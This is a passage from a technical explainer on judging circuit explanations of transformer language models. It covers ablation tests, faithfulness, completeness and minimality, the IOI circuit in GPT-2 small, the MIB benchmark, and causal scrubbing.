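# How to judge a circuit explanation of a neural network: faithfulness, compactness and scope

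## What a circuit explanation is and how it is tested

A circuit explanation claims that a small part of a neural network produces a particular behaviour and describes how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability develop these explanations to try to turn a trained network's computation into steps a person can follow, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. A language model's rules for picking the next word come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, so anyone who wants to know the rules has to recover them afterwards. A wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one, so explanations need to be tested, but researchers disagree about which tests are enough.

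### The model as a graph

A language model takes in a text and predicts what comes next. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The models in question here are transformers, the standard design for language models. In a transformer each token of the text starts out as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer of the model updates that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update of token $i$ at layer $l$ as

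$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $f$ is the contribution of its MLP block. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network that processes each position separately.

The additions in the equation make circuit analysis possible. Each component adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it computes nothing itself but lets later components use the outputs of earlier ones. For example, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in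 layer 2 wrote.

Researchers can draw a model as a graph whose nodes are its components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, though some go down to single neurons. An edge is a connection by which one node reads another's output, and every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its graph still has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The number is this high because each head has three inputs, its query, key and value. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that somebody claims is responsible for a behaviour.

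### A list of parts and an account of what they do

In this literature, "explanation" can mean a list of the heads and connections that produce a behaviour, or an account of what each of them does, for example that a certain head detects names that have already occurred. The algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) produces only the first kind. It isolates the subgraph, and the researcher must then form and test hypotheses about what each node does.

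The distinction matters because the most common test, which switches off everything outside the circuit, checks only the list of components. A circuit can pass even if the description of what its components do is false, because the test doesn't use that description. A correct description of one attention head also doesn't show that the list is complete.

### The running example: indirect object identification

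In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

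Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its main path follows the rule. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position, which signals that the name has already occurred. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same signal by a longer route. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, and induction heads at the second "John" read it from there. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use the signal to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two classes fit the rule less neatly. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled.

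Wang and colleagues tested their account of what the heads do as well as their list of heads in the circuit. To check that name movers copy names in general, they took the vector at a name's position and computed what a name mover would output if it attended only to that position. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not intervene on the MLP blocks, so their circuit is a claim about attention heads when the MLP blocks run as usual.

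### An ablation test, step by step

Ablating a signal means replacing it during a run so that it no longer carries information about the input. A test of an IOI circuit in the style of Hanna and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record the logits of "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on an altered prompt in which the second "John" has become a third name, say "Sally". No name repeats now, and the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". Store the output of every node.
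3. Run the clean prompt again, but on every edge outside the circuit put the stored value from the altered run.
4. Compare the logits with those from the first step.

If the circuit contains what the model needs, "Mary" should still score higher by about the same margin, even though most of the signals in the network now come from a sentence in which Sally hands over the drink.

In symbols, let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ during the third run and $z'_u$ its stored output from the altered prompt. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The input to a node $v$ is then

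$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, where $u$ may itself have received partly altered inputs. The circuit therefore has to compute the answer from the prompt with its own components, without being given intermediate results from the clean run. The formula gives the ordinary clean run when the circuit includes every edge, and the altered run, which serves as the "empty circuit", when it includes none.

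The same swap can be done with a single internal signal. *PatchLens*, a guide to these techniques for non-experts, gives the example of taking one signal from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the signal carried the information that distinguishes the two sentences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several names for this technique, including activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention. A single swap helps to locate a component, while the four-step test above tests a whole circuit because it replaces everything outside the circuit at once.

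Researchers can also choose between replacing nodes and replacing edges. Replacing a node's output changes the input to every later node, while replacing the value on an edge changes the input to only one of them. Replacing edges is therefore a more exact way to test a circuit made up of particular connections.

### What to put in place of the signal

Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros. It is easy to do, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later nodes may depend on the signal's usual level as a constant, in which case zeroing it can break computations unrelated to the task.

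Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over IOI sentences, the ablation would have kept the information that some name occurs twice. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name.

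Resample ablation replaces a signal with its value on another prompt, as in the "Sally" test. Its advantage is that the model actually produces that value on some input, but the other prompt helps define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an IOI example in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test is about choosing the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name in the first place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation can change a circuit's score a good deal.

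### Measuring the output

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the model's score (logit) for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a logit difference of $d$ makes the correct answer $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 on IOI sentences. On a prompt with that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

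Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two outputs over the whole vocabulary. With $P$ for the full model's probabilities and $Q$ for the circuit's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. The value is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they part. Conmy and colleagues use it to decide which edges matter, and it has the practical advantage that nobody needs to pick a wrong answer beforehand.

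Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 3%, while the circuit gives them 20% and 1% and spreads the rest over words like "the" and "him". "Mary" is 20 times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same, about 3.0, and the circuit matches the model perfectly by that measure. But the KL divergence is about 0.41 (using natural logarithms and assuming the other words keep their relative proportions), because the circuit gives the two names a total probability of only 21%, compared with the model's 63%. This mismatch is a failure if the circuit is meant to explain the whole prediction, but not if it is meant to explain only the choice between the two names.

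### The faithfulness ratio

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A raw logit difference of 3 is hard to judge without knowing what the full model scores and what is left when nothing of the circuit remains. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore use a normalised ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

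Here $m$ is the chosen measure averaged over the test prompts, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then the circuit recovers 3 − (−1) = 4 of the 4 − (−1) = 5 points between the empty circuit and the full model, so its faithfulness is 4/5 = 0.8.

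Some papers instead report the circuit's score divided by the model's, ignoring the empty circuit. In the example, this gives 3/4, or 0.75. Wang and colleagues calculate the 87% they report for the IOI circuit this way, so it cannot be compared directly with a normalised score. KL divergence can also be normalised. *MechRL* scales it so that a perfect match scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

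The ratio can exceed 1 because some components, such as the negative name movers in IOI, work against the correct answer. A circuit that leaves them out can reach a higher logit difference than the full model. If it reaches 5 in the example above, its faithfulness is 6/5, or 1.2. Mueller and colleagues point out that people want two different things from the score. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task can welcome 1.2, but someone who wants the whole mechanism should count it as a miss of the same size as 0.8, since the circuit has dropped something the model uses.

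The score can also fall below 0. A circuit can keep components that push towards the wrong name but leave out the ones that counter them, and then it does worse than no circuit at all. In the example, a logit difference of −2 gives a score of −1/5, or −0.2. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges that score below zero even on the kind of sentence an automatic method used to find them. The lowest score is −0.85, for sentences with three people.

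Researchers set by convention how much of a model's performance a circuit must recover. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

### How researchers find circuits

Wang and colleagues worked by hand, starting at the output and tracing back which heads influence the ones already found. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates the search. It also moves from output to input, ablating one edge at a time and permanently deleting the edge if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG, by Hanna and colleagues, uses gradients (how sensitively the output responds to small changes) to estimate the effect of every edge without testing each one separately. It averages the gradients over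 several points between the altered prompt and the clean one, then builds a circuit from high-scoring edges.

### Three questions to ask of a circuit

Suppose such a search yields a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9. That score measures how well the circuit predicts the model's behavior under one kind of intervention, in which everything outside the circuit changes together. It doesn't measure how well the circuit predicts what happens when someone disables a part inside it, or swaps one signal for another that the explanation treats as equivalent.

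A person should be able to understand a circuit explanation. The full model, treated as its own circuit, has a faithfulness of exactly 1 but explains nothing. A circuit of a few hundred unlabelled edges may explain only a little more.

The 0.9 is an average over prompts of a certain form, but readers of the phrase "the IOI circuit" may well assume that the circuit covers any sentence in which one person gives something to another.

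## The view that a good circuit reproduces the behaviour with few parts

Most researchers who publish a circuit test it by switching off everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains. They also try to keep the circuit small.

The best argument for this standard is that it rests on an experiment. A head that attends to "Mary" just before the model outputs "Mary" is only correlated with the output and may contribute nothing to it. But if the model still outputs "Mary" after the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced, the remaining heads are enough, at least under that kind of replacement. A small circuit is also a riskier claim than a large one, because it is correct only if the behaviour can do without more of the model's components. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI uses 1.1% of GPT-2 small's attention heads, counting each head separately at each token position.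 They claim that averages can replace the outputs of the other 98.9%, which could easily have turned out false.

Researchers can also apply this standard without agreeing on what each attention head does. Two groups can run the same test on two circuits and compare the scores, which makes a public benchmark possible.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference on IOI sentences when they mean-ablate every node outside a circuit $C$. The full model $M$ scores $F(M)$. A circuit is faithful if the gap

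$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, which is the 13% missing from its score of 87%. The same circuit gets other scores under other ablations.

A circuit can have a small gap and still leave out part of the mechanism, as Wang and colleagues show with a toy model. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gets the answer right if either of them does (a logical OR). Then $C_1$ alone reproduces the behaviour with a gap of zero. But anyone who took $C_1$ for the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the model to fail once $C_1$ was removed, when $C_2$ would still give the right answer.

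Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch this. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out". The circuit and the model have to match when both are intact, and they have to go on matching when both lose the same parts. In the toy model, take $K = C_1$, and say that a working circuit gives a logit difference of 3.5 and a broken one gives 0. With $C_1$ knocked out, the proposed circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still scores 3.5. The incompleteness score is 3.5, as bad as it can be.

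The third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For every node $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the toy model the right answer is the circuit containing both $C_1$ and $C_2$, yet removing one node of $C_1$ from it changes nothing as long as $C_2$ works. Knock out $C_2$ first, and the same node turns out to be indispensable.

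### How the IOI circuit did

The situation in the OR example occurred in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected performance to collapse. They searched again for heads that affect the output directly and found new ones doing the copying. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble ordinary name movers even before the knockout, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the last two lean towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely on any single one.

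"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced one group's values with those from an altered prompt, let everything else recompute, and measured what the model lost. The loss was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. Removing a head that sat idle until the name movers failed would cause no loss, so at least some of the backups seem to be working all along. The name movers look unimportant here because other heads compensate when they are disrupted. When the researchers held sampled sets of downstream heads at their normal values to prevent this, the order reversed, with a loss of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Any method that scores heads one at a time on the intact model can underrate heads in this way.

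Faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one that leaves out the backup and negative name movers and some of the duplicate token and induction heads. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. Its gap to the model is 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's 0.46. Taken literally, these figures make the naive circuit better on faithfulness as well as size.

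Completeness is the criterion that should distinguish the full circuit from the naive one, but testing it in full is infeasible. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each would need its own run over the test sentences. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways. When they drew $K$ at random, or used a whole class of heads such as the name movers, the full circuit matched the model closely and the naive circuit didn't. When they built $K$ greedily, adding whichever node most increased the mismatch, incompleteness scores reached 3.09 for the full circuit, against an original logit difference of 3.56, and were similarly large for the naive circuit.

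Removing certain sets of heads from both the full circuit and the model makes the two differ almost as much as a model that does the task differs from one that has no preference between the names. The sets found by greedy search usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wang and colleagues' account is about classes of heads, and when they knocked out whole classes, the circuit behaved as the model did. The account isn't reliable for predicting the effect of removing an arbitrary combination of heads.

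Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. For a suitably chosen $K$, each head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding the missing parts directly. It removes a known set of components, then ranks the remaining ones by how much more ablating each one hurts performance than it did before the removal. On IOI, this recovers the documented backup heads and closes much of the incompleteness gap. The paper also shows that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its tests also cover eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

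### Where the definitions go wrong

Wang and colleagues' formulas don't always match the plain-language ideas behind them. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme's winter 2023–24 cohort, constructed small counterexamples in a post on the forum LessWrong. In one of them, a node A does the whole task by itself. The model has two more nodes. One always outputs −1, the other always outputs +1, and the model adds all three outputs together. The constants cancel when both are present, but one without the other ruins the answer. With zero ablation, the criteria give these verdicts:

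| Circuit | Score $F$ | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The full model passes all three criteria although two of its three nodes are useless. It counts as minimal because removing either constant alone drops the score to 0, and the definition doesn't require testing the removal of both together. So a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets all three criteria.

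In the middle row, the circuit with A and +1 is incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete. This is strange because "incomplete" ordinarily means that something is missing. The formula gives this result because it includes the case where $K$ is empty, in which the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap. Any unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete, whatever the reason. The test also only removes nodes from the circuit, so it can't show whether adding one would help.

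Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the model is divided into nodes. If a researcher treats the two constants as one node, removing that node has no effect, so the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting a useless node in two can therefore make a non-minimal circuit minimal, even though one would expect a finer description to reveal more unnecessary parts.

The example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces a node that always outputs +1 with its average, which is also +1, so the two constants no longer look necessary. But the same problem arises under mean ablation if two nodes behave differently on the task than on the reference prompts and their effects cancel. In the real IOI circuit, the name movers and negative name movers push in opposite directions, though they don't cancel completely. Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality for every subset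 of nodes, which would fix the definition but bring back the exponential search.

They also question whether completeness should require including backup heads, and call this a design decision with arguments on both sides. A backup head that contributes nothing to an ordinary run does not belong in an explanation of how the model arrived at "Mary" on that run. But leaving it out makes the explanation wrong if the purpose is to disable the behaviour or predict the effect of damage.

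### Removing the circuit instead of the rest

A cheaper test of completeness needs one ablation where Wang and colleagues' definition needs millions. Remove the circuit itself, leave the rest of the model running, and see how much of the behaviour remains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, following Marks and colleagues, put this on the same scale as the faithfulness ratio:

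$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it should eliminate the behaviour. In the OR example, $C_1$ alone scores 1 on both, which shows that it is incomplete, while the two circuits together score 1 and 0. Apart from the scaling, this completeness measure is Wang and colleagues' criterion for the single case where $K$ is the whole circuit. It can detect a complete set of spare components outside the circuit, but not the mismatches that a greedy search over smaller subsets found in IOI.

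Arora and colleagues applied both measures to subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task and evaluated them on 40 held-out pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of individual dimensions of the blocks' outputs, so the number of parts means little unless the report of a circuit defines what counts as a part.

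Removing a circuit can also destroy a behaviour because the circuit includes components that most of the model's abilities depend on, in which case the removal damages other tasks as well as IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore report two numbers. "Kill" is one minus the completeness ratio above, so 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component. "Net" is kill on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks from the same removal. On Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks but had a negative net score on three. This version tended to rank the same heads highest for different tasks.

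### Statistical tests of published circuits

We can't tell from the number alone whether a score of 87% is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treated this as a statistical question. The circuit hypothesis is the idea that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. Shi and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis holds, a circuit should pass three strict tests.

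The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each score higher on about half of the prompts, as they should if they perform equally well. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit was solely responsible for the behaviour. The minimality test removes one edge of the circuit at a time and compares the effect with a baseline. To get the baseline, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, which presumably does nothing useful, and measure the effect of removing one of the path's edges. A circuit edge counts as unnecessary if removing it has no greater effect than this.

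The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic, in transformers that researchers had compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models and include circuits for induction, the docstring task and greater-than. In induction, the model continues a sequence that has appeared before, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". In the docstring task, it predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. In greater-than, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

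| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed everything are the two from GPT-2 small. Induction and docstring come from toy transformers.

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail. Passes on the equivalence and independence tests also call for some caution, because a circuit passes when the data give no significant evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

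Shi and colleagues found that the greater-than and IOI circuits were not minimal, since they could delete about half the edges of the first and about 20% of those in the second with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' heads all passed minimality, but the two tests treat redundancy in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues may knock out other heads first to reveal what a head contributes, while Shi and colleagues delete a single edge from an otherwise intact circuit. In the OR example, the circuit with both halves passes Wang and colleagues' test and fails Shi and colleagues'. Some of the edges that could be deleted from the IOI circuit may belong to the backups that completeness requires. So a researcher can't require a circuit to include every backup and also require every part to matter when it alone is removed.

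The best support for this view came from the less strict tests, in which Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random subgraphs of the same model. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random subgraphs, even when those contained 90% of the model's edges. That is striking, but even a large random subgraph can easily miss some of a circuit's edges. If each edge has a 90% chance of being included, a random subgraph has about a 0.5% chance of containing all the edges of a 50-edge circuit. The comparison shows that the published circuits include edges that matter, but not that they are the best choice.

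When Shi and colleagues used replacement values from an altered prompt, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. One possible reason for the greater damage is that replacing everything gives the model's answer to the altered prompt, which may be neutral, while replacing only part of the model can leave components that push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

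### From single circuits to whole curves

Which of two circuits is better if one has 1% of the edges and a faithfulness of 0.8, and the other has 3% and 0.95? Mueller and colleagues avoid the question in their benchmark, MIB, by scoring methods for finding circuits instead of single circuits. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

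$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, which favours circuits made of components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. The best value is 0, which favours circuits that behave like the model. The benchmark estimates both areas by measuring circuits of ten sizes and joining the points with straight lines.

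Two invented curves show the difference. One method reaches a faithfulness of 1 at the smallest size and stays there. Another stays at 0 up to half the model's edges and then jumps to 2. Both have a CPR of 1, because the second method's overshoot offsets its earlier shortfall, but the first has a CMD of 0 and the second a CMD of 1.

MIB covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its private test set for IOI uses names and objects that are not in the public data. To compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Node circuits did poorly when the benchmark launched in 2025, probably because each node uses up so many of the edges a circuit is allowed. EAP-IG performed best on average.

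Mueller and colleagues also included a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, to check whether a method finds the right edges. They measured the chance that a method ranks a true circuit edge above an edge from outside the circuit. The best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. Exact activation patching, which ablates every edge separately and has the lowest CMD for IOI in GPT-2, scored 0.28. It ran on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure. Still, a method can score very well at reproducing behaviour in one model and do worse than chance at identifying a known mechanism in another.

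The scores also give little weight to the smallest circuits, which is a weakness in a standard that values smallness. Both integrals weight each range of sizes by the share of edges it spans, so the range from 50% to 100% of the model accounts for half the score and everything below 1% for about a hundredth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any measured size up to 1% of the edges, and everything from 2% on, would have a CMD of about 0.014, within the 0.01 to 0.02 range of the best methods on IOI. A method can therefore get a near-perfect score while failing completely at the smallest sizes, which are the ones a person might be able to read.

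### Results on the benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Progress on MIB has been fast, but it depends heavily on the score used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition with three teams and eight methods for finding circuits. One team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This lowered CMD on IOI to 0.01 or 0.02 in three of the four models and 0.04 in the fourth. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, the same method got 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Another team, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averaged the edge scores of several existing methods and reported the best CMD and CPR on the leaderboard at the time. Arad and colleagues' table has results for this ensemble on only two models. For IOI in GPT-2, its CPR is 2.43, up from 1.85 for EAP-IG,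 and its CMD is 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's.

Those two numbers can't come from the same circuits. For any one curve, CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The ensemble must have produced two separate series of circuits for one task, presumably one that strengthens the right answer and one that reproduces the model's behaviour. With a CPR of 2.43, the circuits, averaged over sizes, give "Mary" a much larger lead over the alternative than GPT-2 does.

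By September 2026 the gap had widened. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, where the runner-up has 1.95. Its method, MAttr, learns a ranking of all components. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, replaces the signals of lower-ranked components with values from an altered prompt, and adjusts the ranking to improve the result. One run yields circuits of every size, each contained in the next larger one.

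Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Besides overshoot, they point out that even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They instead propose a measure called compactness, based on how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, which can't exceed 100%. It spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

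Vaidyanathan and colleagues then rescored MAttr's released circuits alongside those of their own method, JuntaLearner, in October 2026. JuntaLearner looks for sets of components whose joint removal most reduces performance on the task, starting with large sets and narrowing them down. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, $1 - \text{CMD}$ came to 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12. Most of MAttr's advantage on CPR was overshoot, because its developers trained it to maximise the margin for the right answer rather than to match the model's margin.

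Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarise the curves in a third way, which changes the ranking again. They cap faithfulness at 1 and average over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so methods that recover the behaviour with small circuits score higher. MAttr then scores higher than JuntaLearner for faithfulness on MIB, because its curve rises at smaller sizes. In one of their examples from Qwen3, one curve recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while another stays at zero until about 1% of the components and then rises above 1. The first curve scores lower on both CPR (0.94 against 1.01) and $1 - \text{CMD}$ (0.94 against 0.95), but higher on the capped logarithmic average (0.76 against 0.59).

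The split between the two methods also appears outside MIB. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, MAttr beat JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight, while JuntaLearner won on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen. MAttr learns by ablating what lies outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, and JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit itself, as a kill test does. The comparison comes from JuntaLearner's developers, and their default settings only roughly matched the older procedure of patching every head separately, scoring 0.65 against 0.64 on kill and 0.59 each on faithfulness. JuntaLearner's practical advantage over exact patching is speed on large models, since it took about 15 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B and exact patching took 97.

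## The view that an explanation must say which activations can be swapped

Suppose two researchers agree on the 26 heads of the IOI circuit but disagree about what the S-inhibition heads carry. One thinks they carry the repeated name, "John". The other thinks they carry its position, so that they send the same signal whenever the second of two people is the one who repeats. An ablation test can't settle this, because both explanations list the same heads, but swapping activations could. A researcher could take the heads' signal from "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" and put it into the sentence about Mary and John. The swap should leave the answer unchanged if the signal is a position, but should make the model worse at giving the right answer if the signal is a name, because the new signal would be about Tom.

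On this view, a hypothesis about a circuit must state what each part represents as well as list the parts. What the parts represent determines which activations (internal signals) researchers can exchange between inputs without changing the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a test of this kind in 2022, treats a hypothesis as a definition of which exchanges preserve the output. A hypothesis that allows more exchanges is more specific and can fail in more ways.

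### How causal scrubbing works

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write a hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping between them. The graph $G$ computes exactly what the model computes. The smaller graph $I$, the interpretation, has nodes that compute features a person can name. The mapping $c$ pairs each node of $I$ with a node of $G$. It specifies which activation goes with which feature, but not what the activation looks like when the feature is present. Nodes of $G$ without a partner in $I$ count as unimportant.

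Their teaching example is a model that takes three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D reads A, B and C and produces the output. According to the hypothesis, A represents "$z_1 > 3$", B represents "$z_2 > 3$", D represents "at least one of these is true", and C doesn't matter. One scrubbed run goes like this:

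1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "true".
2. For A, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on whether $z_1 > 3$, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For B, separately pick an input that agrees with the reference on whether $z_2 > 3$, say (1, 9, 2).
4. For C, pick any input at all.
5. Compute A using only the 8 from its input, and fill in the other two numbers from yet another random input, since A is supposed to ignore them. Do the same for B with the 9.
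6. Compute D from these values of A, B and C, and compare its output with the right answer for the reference.

In a deeper network the procedure is recursive. The input chosen for A becomes the reference for the nodes that feed A, and so on back to the input layer. The model then runs on a mix of inputs that share only the features named in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, D should still output "true".

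Suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, and A actually switches on only when $z_1 > 6$. An ablation test of the circuit {A, B} replaces only C, so the circuit passes regardless of what A responds to. Scrubbing reveals the mistake. With (8, 2, 5) as the reference, the replacement for the 8 can be any digit from 4 to 9. Half of these digits leave A off, and B is off too, so the output is wrong half the time.

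Chan and colleagues repeat this over many references and average the loss, the penalty a model gets for putting low probability on the right answer. They put the result on a scale like that of the faithfulness ratio:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

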